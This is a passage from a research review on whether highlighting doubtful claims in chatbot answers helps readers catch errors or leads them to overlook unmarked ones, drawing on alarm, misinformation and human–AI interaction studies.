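If people assume that unmarked items have been approved, a designer could also mark the approved items. Readers would then know that an unmarked item had not been checked. Pennycook and colleagues tested this with a third group, who saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines and "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each type of headline.

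| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The implied truth effect disappeared and slightly reversed among people who saw both stamps. Afterwards, 16.0% of them said they thought unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 38.3% of people who had seen only "FALSE" stamps. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people draw inferences from a missing stamp, because changing what a missing stamp meant changed how they responded to it.

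The remedy also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked, and it relied on every headline stamped "TRUE" being true. A claim scorer will sometimes mark a false claim as verified, which gives the reader more reason to believe it than if it were unmarked.

Positive marks are also unlikely to help if the problem is attention. Readers drawn to the orange phrases may still skip the rest of the text when it is marked green, and they would have more of an excuse for skipping it.

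A simpler option is to show when the software has finished checking and what it covered. Microsoft once removed the message that a spelling check was complete, because it seemed pointless. According to Microsoft's *The spelling check is complete*, users complained so loudly that the company put it back. Without the message, they couldn't tell whether the check had finished or the program had stopped working. A chatbot could also show which passages its scorer had skipped, though none of these studies tested whether this changes what people believe.

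### How far the results apply to chatbot answers

These studies make it plausible that some readers will miss more unmarked errors when a chatbot's answer has flags, but they are a poor guide to how many. The losses ranged from about one point on a 100-point rating scale to half of all detections, and some comparisons found no loss.

As the break-even rule implies, people who would have caught many errors alone have the most to lose from a display. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants knew what they had just said, so they found 82% of the unmarked errors without help. Galletta's high scorers lost more than the low scorers. Many chatbot users know less about the subject and would catch few errors in a plain answer, but a display could still make them more confident in a false claim and more willing to repeat it.

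Readers may also judge unmarked text differently within a single answer. A "FALSE" stamp on one headline is weak evidence about the next, because headlines come from many publishers. But one model writes all the claims in a chatbot's answer, and its errors tend to cluster, so a reader who sees three orange phrases in a paragraph might reasonably become more suspicious of the plain text around them. That suspicion would work against the implied truth effect, and none of these experiments shows which would be stronger.

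## Whether graded colours work better than simple warnings

Supporters of displays propose to solve the problem of unmarked text by grading every claim. On a scale from red to green, the wrong date of Marie Curie's death (0.71) would appear in yellowish green and no longer look the same as her correct date of birth (0.96), so a careful reader might look it up.

Graded colours could help a lot if they sort claims well. In the critics' example, the better scorer flagged 160 of 1,000 claims and left 30 errors among the other 840. Suppose the software divides those 840 into 140 yellow claims, 20 of them false, and 700 green claims, 10 of them false. A reader with time for 300 checks can look up every flagged and yellow claim, and will accept 10 errors. With a simple warning, the same reader would check the 160 flagged claims and 140 unmarked ones at random, and would accept about 25 errors.

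The benefit disappears if readers treat yellow as green, because they will then check only the flagged claims and accept all 30 errors.

A designer could also create the yellow level by dividing the flagged claims, perhaps into 80 red ones (55 false) and 80 yellow ones (15 false). A reader who ignores yellow then accepts 45 errors, more than with plain orange flags. Whether a middle level helps therefore depends on which claims it covers and how people respond to it. Alarm researchers have studied this question since the 1980s.

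### Likelihood alarms

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm in 1988. It indicates how likely a problem is, whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off. They built one version with colours and another with synthetic speech. Participants did a tracking task while judging from four numbers whether a signal was present, and the alarm gave an estimate at one of four levels. An ordinary alarm would have stayed silent at two of those levels, so this design is closer to colouring every claim than most later ones, which divided only the alerts into levels.

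According to Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm did not affect tracking in that experiment, but it helped people with the alarm task when tracking was difficult. Only four people took part.

A larger experiment produced better evidence for grading. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, gave 30 students several tasks based on flying. When an alarm sounded, the students could ignore it or check the state of two engines on a second screen. Each session had 100 alarms, 18 of them true. In the ordinary alarm system, all 100 looked and sounded the same, while the graded system divided them into 16 red "danger" alarms, 88% of them true, and 84 yellow "warning" alarms, 5% of them true.

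With the ordinary alarm, students checked 56% of the true alarms and 54% of the false ones, so they could hardly tell true from false. With the graded alarm, they checked 80% of the true alarms and 27% of the false ones. They found 14 of the 18 problems in about 37 checks with the graded alarm, compared with 10 in about 54 checks with the ordinary one. The increase in true alarms checked was larger when the students were busier.

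Supporters of graded displays would hope for this result, and "responding" here meant checking, as it would for a reader. But both alarms detected every engine problem, so there was never a problem when no alarm sounded. The experiment is good evidence that grades help people choose which flags to check, but it can't show whether they help people find errors that a scorer rates as reliable.

### Wickens and Colcombe's pilots

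Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, each with 12 student pilots, used a traffic alert that was about 75% reliable. The pilots also used a version with three levels. The border of the traffic display turned red for a predicted conflict and amber for a possible one, or a voice said "conflict conflict" or "traffic traffic".

Overall, pilots detected conflicts no faster or more accurately with the third level than with the simple alert, and in the first experiment their tracking was about 7% worse with the third level.

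The effect depended on workload. In the first experiment, pilots responded faster with three alert levels than with two when tracking was easy, but more slowly when it was difficult. In the second, when tracking was difficult, three levels made pilots less accurate, and also slower if the alert was visual. Grading therefore seemed to hurt pilots when they were busiest, whereas it had helped Bustamante and Bliss's students most when they were busy.

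The difference may come from what the middle level meant in each study. Bustamante and Bliss's yellow alarms were false 95% of the time, so a busy student had good reason to ignore them. Wickens and Colcombe's amber alerts covered aircraft that would pass three miles away, which counted as a conflict, or four miles away, which didn't. About half of these alerts were true, and they marked the cases pilots found hardest to judge. An amber alert gave a busy pilot something else to interpret without indicating what to do.

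With the third level, aircraft that triggered no alert were also only slightly less likely to be in conflict. In the first experiment, 28% of them were, compared with 29% with the simple alert.

Yellow highlighting in a chatbot's answer could mark claims that are nearly always true, which a reader in a hurry can leave unchecked. It could also mark claims that are false half the time. The reader should check all of those, so they could just as well be marked red.

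### When the lowest warning becomes the new silence

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), the Berlin researchers Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk studied how many warning levels people use. They asked 44 students to run a simulated chemical plant. The students had to order supplies while deciding whether to repair containers that might be faulty. They couldn't inspect the containers, so they had to rely on the alarm alone.

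Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. One group had a simple alarm that went off for 68 containers, 43% of them faulty. The other groups saw the same 68 alerts split into two or three colours, making three or four levels including green. Before the main task, the students practised with feedback and learned how often each colour was right.

With the simple alarm, students repaired 38 of the 68 containers on average. With three levels, they repaired all 16 red ones and 12 of the 52 yellow ones. With four levels, the results were as follows (the numbers of faulty containers come from the error rates):

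| Colour | Containers | Faulty | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |
| Green | 32 | 1 | – |

Students made fewer mistakes with three levels than with the simple alarm, and fewer still with four. They improved by making fewer unnecessary repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers.

Students who saw four colour levels treated yellow almost exactly like green, so yellow had much the same effect as no warning. One of the 32 green containers was faulty (3%), compared with seven of the 66 green and yellow containers combined (11%).

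This was a sensible way to run the plant, because an unnecessary repair cost as much as a missed fault and only 18% of yellow containers were faulty. For a reader, though, missing an error may be worse than making an unnecessary check. A claim with an 18% chance of being false is worth a three-minute check if a mistake would waste more than about 17 minutes. Readers who responded to yellow as these students did would skip many worthwhile checks.

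People don't always ignore the middle level. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey with the same simulated plant, students who couldn't check the containers acted on 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones. Other students could check conclusively at a glance by opening a picture. They did so for 92% of yellow alerts but only 37% of red ones, and acted on most of the red alerts they didn't check. With this option, students made about equally few mistakes with simple and graded alarms, but got more of their other work done with graded ones. When checking is that easy, the main benefit of grading may be the time it saves.

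Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their four-level alarm had worked because students treated it as a simple alarm with a higher threshold. Their laboratory later tested this with 60 students by adding a simple alarm that went off only for containers the four-level alarm would have marked red or amber. This alarm did better than all the others, and students followed it so closely that they missed only the seven or so faulty containers it failed to mark. Students with the more sensitive simple alarm missed more because they ignored many of its alerts, even though it left only one faulty container unmarked.

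For some displays, fewer, more reliable flags might work better than extra colours. But those students couldn't check anything, and by following the alarm so closely they accepted every fault it missed. Readers who treated a text display the same way would miss every error in unmarked text.

### What chatbot users prefer

Researchers at IBM have compared graded colours with simple flags on chatbot answers. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 104 employees. Its ratings are identical to those in the first of two experiments in Do and colleagues' 2025 paper, so the two papers appear to share that experiment and to cover 208 people in total, not 312.

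Everyone in the first experiment saw the same half-wrong answer, which was about Beyoncé's films, next to a source text that they were told to assume was correct. They rated the plain answer, then the same answer with each kind of marking. The second experiment used a medical question and a human resources question. The results for marks on whole phrases were:

| Design | Trust, first experiment (1–7) | Trust, second experiment (1–7) | Average preference rank, second experiment (1 is best of 7) |
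|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 5.14 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 2.56 |
| Every phrase numbered | 3.21 | 3.55 | 3.56 |

Participants in the second experiment clearly preferred colouring every phrase, ranking it significantly above each of the other designs. The evidence on trust is weaker. All three kinds of marking raised trust compared with the plain answer, but colouring every phrase did not raise it significantly more in either experiment than colouring only the doubtful ones. In the first experiment, colouring every word got a higher rating (3.62) than colouring every phrase, but that difference was not significant either.

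Participants in the first experiment also thought that colouring every phrase made the answer easier to check (4.74 out of 7, compared with 4.29 for the plain answer). In the second experiment, this difference was smaller and not significant, and colouring every word made checking seem harder, perhaps because there were more marks.

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed Google's AI-written answers on subjects such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 people, a representative sample of American adults. Some people saw low-confidence text highlighted in orange, while others also saw high-confidence text highlighted in green. Both versions lowered trust compared with plain answers, though the drop was smaller with green. Although people trusted the highlighted answers less, they also spent less time evaluating them.

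Differences in the answers participants saw may explain why the two studies found opposite results. Most of Do and colleagues' participants had already noticed that the plain answer was poor, so correct marks may have made the system look more competent. Li and Aral's participants saw ordinary search answers, and the orange marks may have given many of them their first reason for doubt.

### Why a trust rating doesn't measure calibration

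Do and colleagues argue that their displays helped calibrate trust. They point out that 87 of the 104 people in the first experiment gave the plain answer a low or middling rating for accuracy, and that this group's trust rose when they saw the marks. Trust fell among the other 17, who had rated the plain answer accurate. The second experiment had the same pattern.

Trust fell among people who had overlooked the errors, which looks like an improvement, but the colours may not have caused it. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more average one the next time, whatever happens in between. Everyone rated the plain answer first, and no group rated it twice, so the experiments can't separate this tendency from the effect of the colours.

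It is also hard to say whether the other 87 people should have trusted the system more, since the answer was still half wrong. A system that flags its mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but a single rating can't show whether people trusted the flags, the unmarked text or both.

To measure trust calibration, researchers need claims that they know to be true or false, and a response to each one. Imagine 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. Two displays each flag 14 of the false claims and none of the true ones, but readers respond to them differently:

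| Claims accepted | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (80) | 56 | 68 | 60 |
| False and flagged (14) | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| False and unmarked (6) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total (100) | 70 | 85 | 67 |

Readers using display A accept 85% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones, so they are no better at telling the two apart than readers without a display. Readers using display B accept slightly fewer claims overall, but they accept 75% of the true ones and only 35% of the false ones. Display A would probably still score higher on a trust questionnaire, because its readers accept more of what they see.

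That gap of 40 percentage points measures how well readers distinguish true claims from false ones, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. It doesn't settle the argument about unmarked text, because Display B has the larger gap even though its readers accept one more unmarked error than readers with no display. To notice this, researchers would have to count unmarked errors separately and compare them with the same errors in a plain answer. For a graded display, they should also compare the share of claims that readers believe at each level with the share that are true.

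In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a display of how much evidence supports a text as a whole. Without any signal, 81 participants gave fabricated texts an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. With the display, they rated true texts 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones. This was a best case, because the researchers made sure the display was always right. When they tested the actual scoring method on 200 answers, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

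A simple warning can also widen the gap between belief in genuine and false answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of both kinds. A warning helped them detect the false answers without significantly reducing their belief in the genuine ones. A graded display therefore has to do better than both a simple warning and plain text.

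### Removing the doubtful parts

Software that can identify a doubtful claim could also remove it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared removing doubtful claims with highlighting them in an experiment with 148 IBM employees. The experiment used biographies written by ChatGPT in which people had labelled every claim as true or false, and 43% of the claims were false.

Each participant read four biographies in one of five designs. In four of the designs, the false parts were either plain, highlighted in orange, replaced by "[..]" or made vague. The fifth showed the true parts in blue. Making a false claim vague can make it true, as when "She died in 1936", said of Curie, might become "She died in the 1930s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

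| Design | Trust in the system (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 3.22 | 78% |
| False parts in orange | 3.23 | 66% |
| True parts in blue | 3.31 | 78% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Participants who saw answers with the false parts removed or made vague trusted them significantly more than those who saw the other three designs. They also judged significantly more statements correctly than those who saw orange highlighting. The difference between orange highlighting and the plain answer could be due to chance.

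In this case the higher trust was deserved, because the text no longer contained the errors and participants didn't need to get better at spotting them. But trust ratings alone can be misleading. The orange group trusted the system as much as the group with the plain answer did, but got fewer statements right.

The result for highlighting is surprising because the colours were never wrong. Someone who rejected every orange claim, or accepted only blue ones, would have judged nearly every statement correctly. Many participants evidently didn't do this, so even a perfect scorer doesn't guarantee good decisions.

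An imperfect scorer would make removal riskier. If the better scorer from the critics' example deleted everything it flagged, 90 true claims would disappear along with 70 errors. Another 30 errors would remain in unmarked text, and the reader wouldn't know which claims to check. Do and Geyer accept that their findings don't apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

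### Whether green means "verified"

Grading every claim replaces unmarked text with green text, and green could be more reassuring than no colour. A reader may think green means someone has verified the claim, when it only means a program gave it a high score. The "TRUE" stamps in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment made people more willing to share headlines, but those stamps reported fact-checkers' verdicts, which are a stronger signal than a colour.

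The evidence on colours is mixed. Li and Aral's participants lost less trust when green appeared alongside orange, which suggests that green reassured them somewhat. The blue marks in Do and Geyer's experiment raised neither trust nor the share of correct judgements. Do and Geyer suggest that so much positive highlighting might have looked like an attempt to manipulate people. Blue may also lack the associations of green, which many people know from traffic lights and pass marks.

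None of these experiments measured whether marking a false claim green makes people more likely to believe it. A direct test would show the same false claim to one group in a plain answer, to a second as unmarked text in an answer with orange flags, and to a third marked green. If the third group believed it most, graded colours would have made people trust a missed error more than simple warnings did.

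When the scorer is good, green claims deserve more trust than the claims a simple warning would leave unmarked. In the example at the start of this section, 1.4% of green claims were false, compared with 3.6% of unmarked claims. But if the scorer were as poor as it was on the obscure topic in the earlier two-topic example, and the display coloured every unflagged claim green, a quarter of the green claims would be false.

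## What highlighting does to accuracy and checking in language-model answers

A display can raise trust without helping anyone catch an error, so some researchers have recorded whether people accept, check or change a highlighted answer.

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered each question in advance, and four of its answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. Groups of 48 saw the model's uncertainty for each word, for each reasoning step, for the whole answer or not at all. The table gives estimates from the study's statistical models:

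| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| By word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| By reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

No display improved accuracy. Marking individual words made people significantly more likely to agree with the model, but agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Agreement was 31 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with or without word marking, so the marking did not make people better at telling them apart.

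It is hard to say how much of this was due to the level of detail, because each display also had its own appearance and scoring method. The word display used word probabilities, while the scores for whole answers and reasoning steps were percentages the model gave when asked, and the researchers adjusted only the step scores. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that different levels call for different methods in practice. That is a fair reason to compare each display together with its scoring method, but the experiment can't separate the effect of marking words from the effect of using word probabilities.

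The researchers also deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, so better scores might have led to better decisions. The whole-answer display showed 87% uncertainty for a wrong answer about when a drug was approved, but only 42% for the wrong answer about Ocella. Some participants noticed that the model's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers.

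Each participant gave one yes or no per question, and a model's answer could contain both red and plain words. The results therefore don't show whether people overlooked more mistakes in the plain words.

### When highlighting helped people search again

An earlier experiment was much more favourable to highlighting. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 120 online workers to pick the better car in each of three pairs, using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. On the third pair, the tool's first reply often gave the wrong cargo space.

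One group of participants saw plain replies. A second group saw red highlighting behind any measurement the model gave a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green behind the rest. On the first two pairs, where the tool was mostly right, all three groups did well. On the last pair, 26% of people chose correctly with plain replies, 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, the numbers who asked a meaningful follow-up question were:

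| | Second pair (reply usually right) | Third pair (reply often wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replies | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Coloured replies | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

People who saw plain replies checked equally rarely whether the reply was right or wrong, while those who saw colours checked more than twice as often when it was wrong. This is a clear example of selective checking, and it supports the case for displays.

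But checking was unusually easy. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first about the last pair, so asking again would usually fix the mistake. Participants in the medical experiment had to search for evidence on difficult questions, and one who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the answers right.

Spatharioti and colleagues also set up the last pair so that the wrong measurement would usually be red, and they did not test what happens when a wrong measurement looks reliable. The experiment is good evidence that people act on accurate flags, but it provides almost no evidence about unmarked errors.

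Even with the colours, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car. In the team's first experiment, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar question right, compared with 47% of people using a tool built on GPT-3.5. The two experiments used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the colours recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by relying on the model.

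### What the highlights measure

Both experiments used word probabilities in at least one display, but only one experiment found a benefit. Research on computer code suggests a reason. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers faulty code from the 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to fix each of three programs: one with no highlights, one with highlights on low-probability code, and one with highlights on code that other programmers were likely to change.

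A low probability often means only that the model had many acceptable options. When it names a new variable, for example, dozens of names would work, so each gets a low probability. The probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", and missed obvious mistakes such as "true" where the programming language requires "True".

To predict changes, the researchers first had nine other programmers fix the same code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had edited. These highlights mostly fell on real errors.

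| Highlights | Minutes per program | Tests passed | Highlighted code left alone | Other code left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% | – | 79.3% |
| Low-probability code | 9.6 | 30% | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 | 50% | 35.3% | 87.1% |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights on likely edits than with probability highlights. The advantage of the likely-edit highlights over plain code was less certain, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The probability highlights gave no benefit over plain code on any measure.

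Word probabilities worked for the car measurements partly because Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only numbers. A car's cargo space has just one correct value, so a low probability for that number is a reasonable sign of error. In an ordinary sentence, a model may split probability between two words that mean the same thing. A display that shades every word by probability therefore mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts.

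The last column of the table is not good evidence that highlights make people neglect unmarked text. Programmers with the likely-edit highlights left more of the unmarked code alone, but the 79.3% for plain code covers the whole program, including the faulty parts that those highlights would have marked. Excluding those parts would raise the figure even if nobody's behaviour changed.

A rough calculation from the study's averages implies that the likely-edit highlights covered about 23% of the code. If programmers who saw plain code left 53% of that code unchanged, they must have left 87.1% of the rest unchanged, the same share as programmers who saw the highlights. Researchers would need to compare the same unmarked code in both conditions to find out whether highlights caused neglect.

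The number of tests passed can't settle the question either, as one program shows. Its only likely-edit highlight was on an unnecessary zero. A programmer who deleted the zero and changed nothing else would pass every test, but the program would still fail in one situation that the tests didn't cover.

The likely-edit highlights were also close to a best case, because Vasconcelos and colleagues built them from people's corrections to the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict corrections to code that nobody has fixed yet.

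### Less trust in bad advice, and perhaps in good advice

Highlights can also make people reject a model's correct answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

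Some people saw plain advice. Others saw low-probability words in pink or red, or saw plain advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A fourth group saw advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people in the first three groups switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own:

| Advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
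| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |

Highlighting significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice fell by almost as much, although that fall could be due to chance. In a second task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and highlighting significantly reduced the share who fully adopted helpful advice, from 47% to 30%. Together, the two tasks suggest that highlighting made people warier of the model in general but did little to help them tell when it was wrong.

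The reminder's success is awkward for supporters of per-claim displays because it was only a general warning. On the LSAT questions, it was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved the balance between accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice. It may have led people to reread the argument. But the result rests on two questions, and the reminder brought no comparable improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would learn to ignore a fixed reminder.

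Participants were asked not to look anything up, so highlights could not help by leading them to check a source. Someone who doubted a red phrase could only reread the advice or return to their first answer, which was right just 36% of the time.

Similar highlights made people less accepting of the model's answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment but more accepting in the medical one. One possible reason is that participants in the first had already committed to an answer and used a few red words as an excuse to keep it. Most people in the medical experiment had no answer of their own to defend, and long stretches without dark red may have reassured them. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

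Bo and colleagues recorded whether people accepted the advice as a whole. They did not compare how often people accepted wrong advice when the faulty step was highlighted and when it was not.

### Whether displays prompt checking or replace it

The car experiment shows that colours can prompt people to check, but in the medical experiment the step-by-step display reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%.

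Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display itself as a form of verification. Working through its linked boxes of arguments may have felt like checking, but all of the arguments and figures came from the same model that wrote the answer. Twelve of the people who saw this display said they had not verified the answers, compared with five of those who saw a score for the whole answer and four of those who saw marked words.

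The reduction in checking may have done little harm, since accuracy was about the same as in the group that checked more. People with the step-by-step display also aimed their checks better, checking less when the model was right than when it was wrong, whereas people without a display showed no significant difference. But they didn't save a significant amount of time, and they became less confident in their own answers.

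*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 professionals in film, journalism, games and related fields developed climate stories with an AI assistant. The assistant quoted from a collection of research documents and provided numbered citations. In one version, it also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how closely the words matched the source, and clicking the quotation opened the source at that point.

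Trust was 5.11 out of 7 with the underlines and 4.58 without them. The study's abstract also reports more source views, but the increase from 1.8 to 2.6 per person could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.256). Only source visits shorter than 30 seconds rose significantly, from about 0.3 to 1.3 per person.

People seem to have used the underlines instead of the numbered citations to inspect quotations quickly, and it isn't clear that they inspected the sources much more. They hovered over citations about six times as often with the underlines, but 525 of the 555 hovers were over the underlines themselves, which the other version didn't have. The other 30 were over the numbered citations, compared with about 90 in the version without underlines. People did pay more attention to the doubtful quotations, hovering over each yellow or red underline about 3.2 times, compared with 0.9 times for each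 green one.

Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations flagged yellow or red and found that 79 (94%) were wrong. They did not check the other 1,256 quotations, which were green. If 6% of those were wrong, about as many errors would have been left unflagged as were flagged. Probably fewer than 6% of the green quotations were invented, because green required a close match with the source. But a close match shows only that the words are in the document, not that they are true or support the story. The researchers didn't measure whether participants caught any errors, flagged or not.

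Martin-Boyle and colleagues' display of claims and evidence lowered trust but didn't significantly increase how often people clicked on sources and evidence. Neither higher nor lower trust reliably indicates that people are checking more.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to help people choose which parts of an answer to check. They asked 18 regular chatbot users to check long answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate, and allowed only five checks per answer. One version of the display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, highlighted specific words, phrases and relationships, ranked them by how much they needed checking, and explained what might be wrong with each.

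People spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free text with sentence labels, but only 0.13 with U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements about what they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with labels, but this difference could be due to chance.

U-Lens therefore helped people find places worth checking. But everyone had to make exactly five checks, so the experiment couldn't show whether U-Lens made people check less, which was the source of the harm in the critics' case. The experiment also couldn't show how either version compares with a plain answer, because both included a display.

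Mei and colleagues' interviews suggest that some people neglected unmarked text, though the researchers didn't count the errors people missed there. One participant admitted to not reading it "very carefully", and another said that if U-Lens didn't mark a sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A third participant, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the highlights. But 13 of the 18 said that U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct.

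### How an overall result can hide missed errors

None of these studies compared how often people caught the same unmarked errors with and without a display. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy could find no effect even if the display had two large effects in opposite directions. Suppose an experiment contains 100 false claims, half of them flagged:

| | False claims | Caught without a display | Caught with a display |
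|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 20 | 32 |
| Unmarked | 50 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The display helps people catch 12 more flagged errors but makes them miss 12 more unmarked ones, so its effect doesn't show up in the total number of errors caught.

The number of errors people catch also depends on how many the researchers set the display to flag. People with the same habits would catch about 50 of 100 errors if the display flagged 70 of them, but only about 30 if it flagged 30. The same display could therefore look helpful, useless or harmful in different experiments, even if people behaved identically in all of them.

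The lack of improvement in the medical experiment might hide effects like these, or the displays might have had little effect on accuracy. The published averages aren't enough to tell which. The benefit in the car experiment is easier to interpret because it came from an error that was usually flagged, but we can't use it to predict what would happen with a scorer that missed more errors.

Vertanen and Kristensson's dictation experiment counted underlined errors and other errors separately. With underlining, participants did better on the underlined errors but apparently worse on the others, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

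### The missing experiment

The three-group test suggested above for green marks could be extended to whole answers. One group would read the answers plain, one with orange flags, and one with every claim coloured. Each false claim would be flagged for some readers and unmarked for others, so a difference between flagged and unmarked errors couldn't arise just because some errors are easier to spot.

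A study should have readers correct the answer before passing it on, as in Mei and colleagues' experiment, but let them decide how many checks to make. Asking them to rate every claim would make them look at each one, which would hide any neglect of unmarked text. They should also be free to search the web, while the software records what they look up.

The main result would be the share of unmarked errors that readers correct, compared with the same errors in the plain answer. The researchers would also need to report:

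- how many flagged errors readers correct;
- how many true claims they wrongly change;
- how many checks they make, and on which claims; and
- how long they take.

Errors should also be much rarer than in the medical experiment, to match current chatbots. Suppose each person reads 50 claims, five of them false, and the display flags three of the false ones. That leaves only two unmarked errors per person to measure, so the experiment has to be fairly large.

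If readers of the plain answer catch 40% of those errors, a study would need about 350 independent judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. Two judgements by the same person aren't fully independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the value Villavicencio and colleagues used to plan their study, each group would need about 210 people. Three groups would need about 630, a little over three times the number who took part in the medical experiment.

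If readers caught fewer unmarked errors, that would confirm that flags shift their attention or belief. Records of checks and times would then help researchers tell whether readers had made a sensible trade-off or had stopped checking claims still worth the effort.

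## How accurate and stable the scores are

In many of the experiments with readers, researchers set the scores by hand or made sure the colours were correct. A working display has to score claims that nobody has checked. Developers can do this in several ways, but each method inherently misses certain errors, so the choice of method partly determines which mistakes end up in unmarked text.

### Word probabilities and stated confidence

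A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Villavicencio and colleagues used these probabilities for the red shading in their word display. They removed punctuation and took the geometric mean of the token probabilities within each word. A surname made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so its uncertainty is 40%.

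Averaging over the words in a claim gives it a score. As with the computer code, a low score may reflect only a choice of wording. A false claim gets a high score if the model assigns its words probabilities near 1, as may happen with a popular misconception.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether a claim is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as the score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that asking for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and that averaging five replies helped. Having the model reason first did not reliably help.

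Stated confidence avoids the problem of wording, but a model that has learned a false date will probably also state high confidence in it. In tests of more than 50 models, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* found that word probabilities gave better scores than stated confidence.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A scorer can also have the model answer the same question several times. Facts the model has learned well tend to come back unchanged, while invented details tend to vary. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many versions of this idea on five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. One of the simplest did about as well as any:

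1. Generate the original answer and ten more answers to the same prompt.
2. Split the original answer into claims.
3. For each claim, use a small language model to estimate how likely it is that each new answer supports the claim.
4. Average the ten estimates.

If four of the new answers give 1936 as the year of Marie Curie's death and six give 1934, the claim "She died in 1936" scores about 0.4. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit from using more than five new answers.

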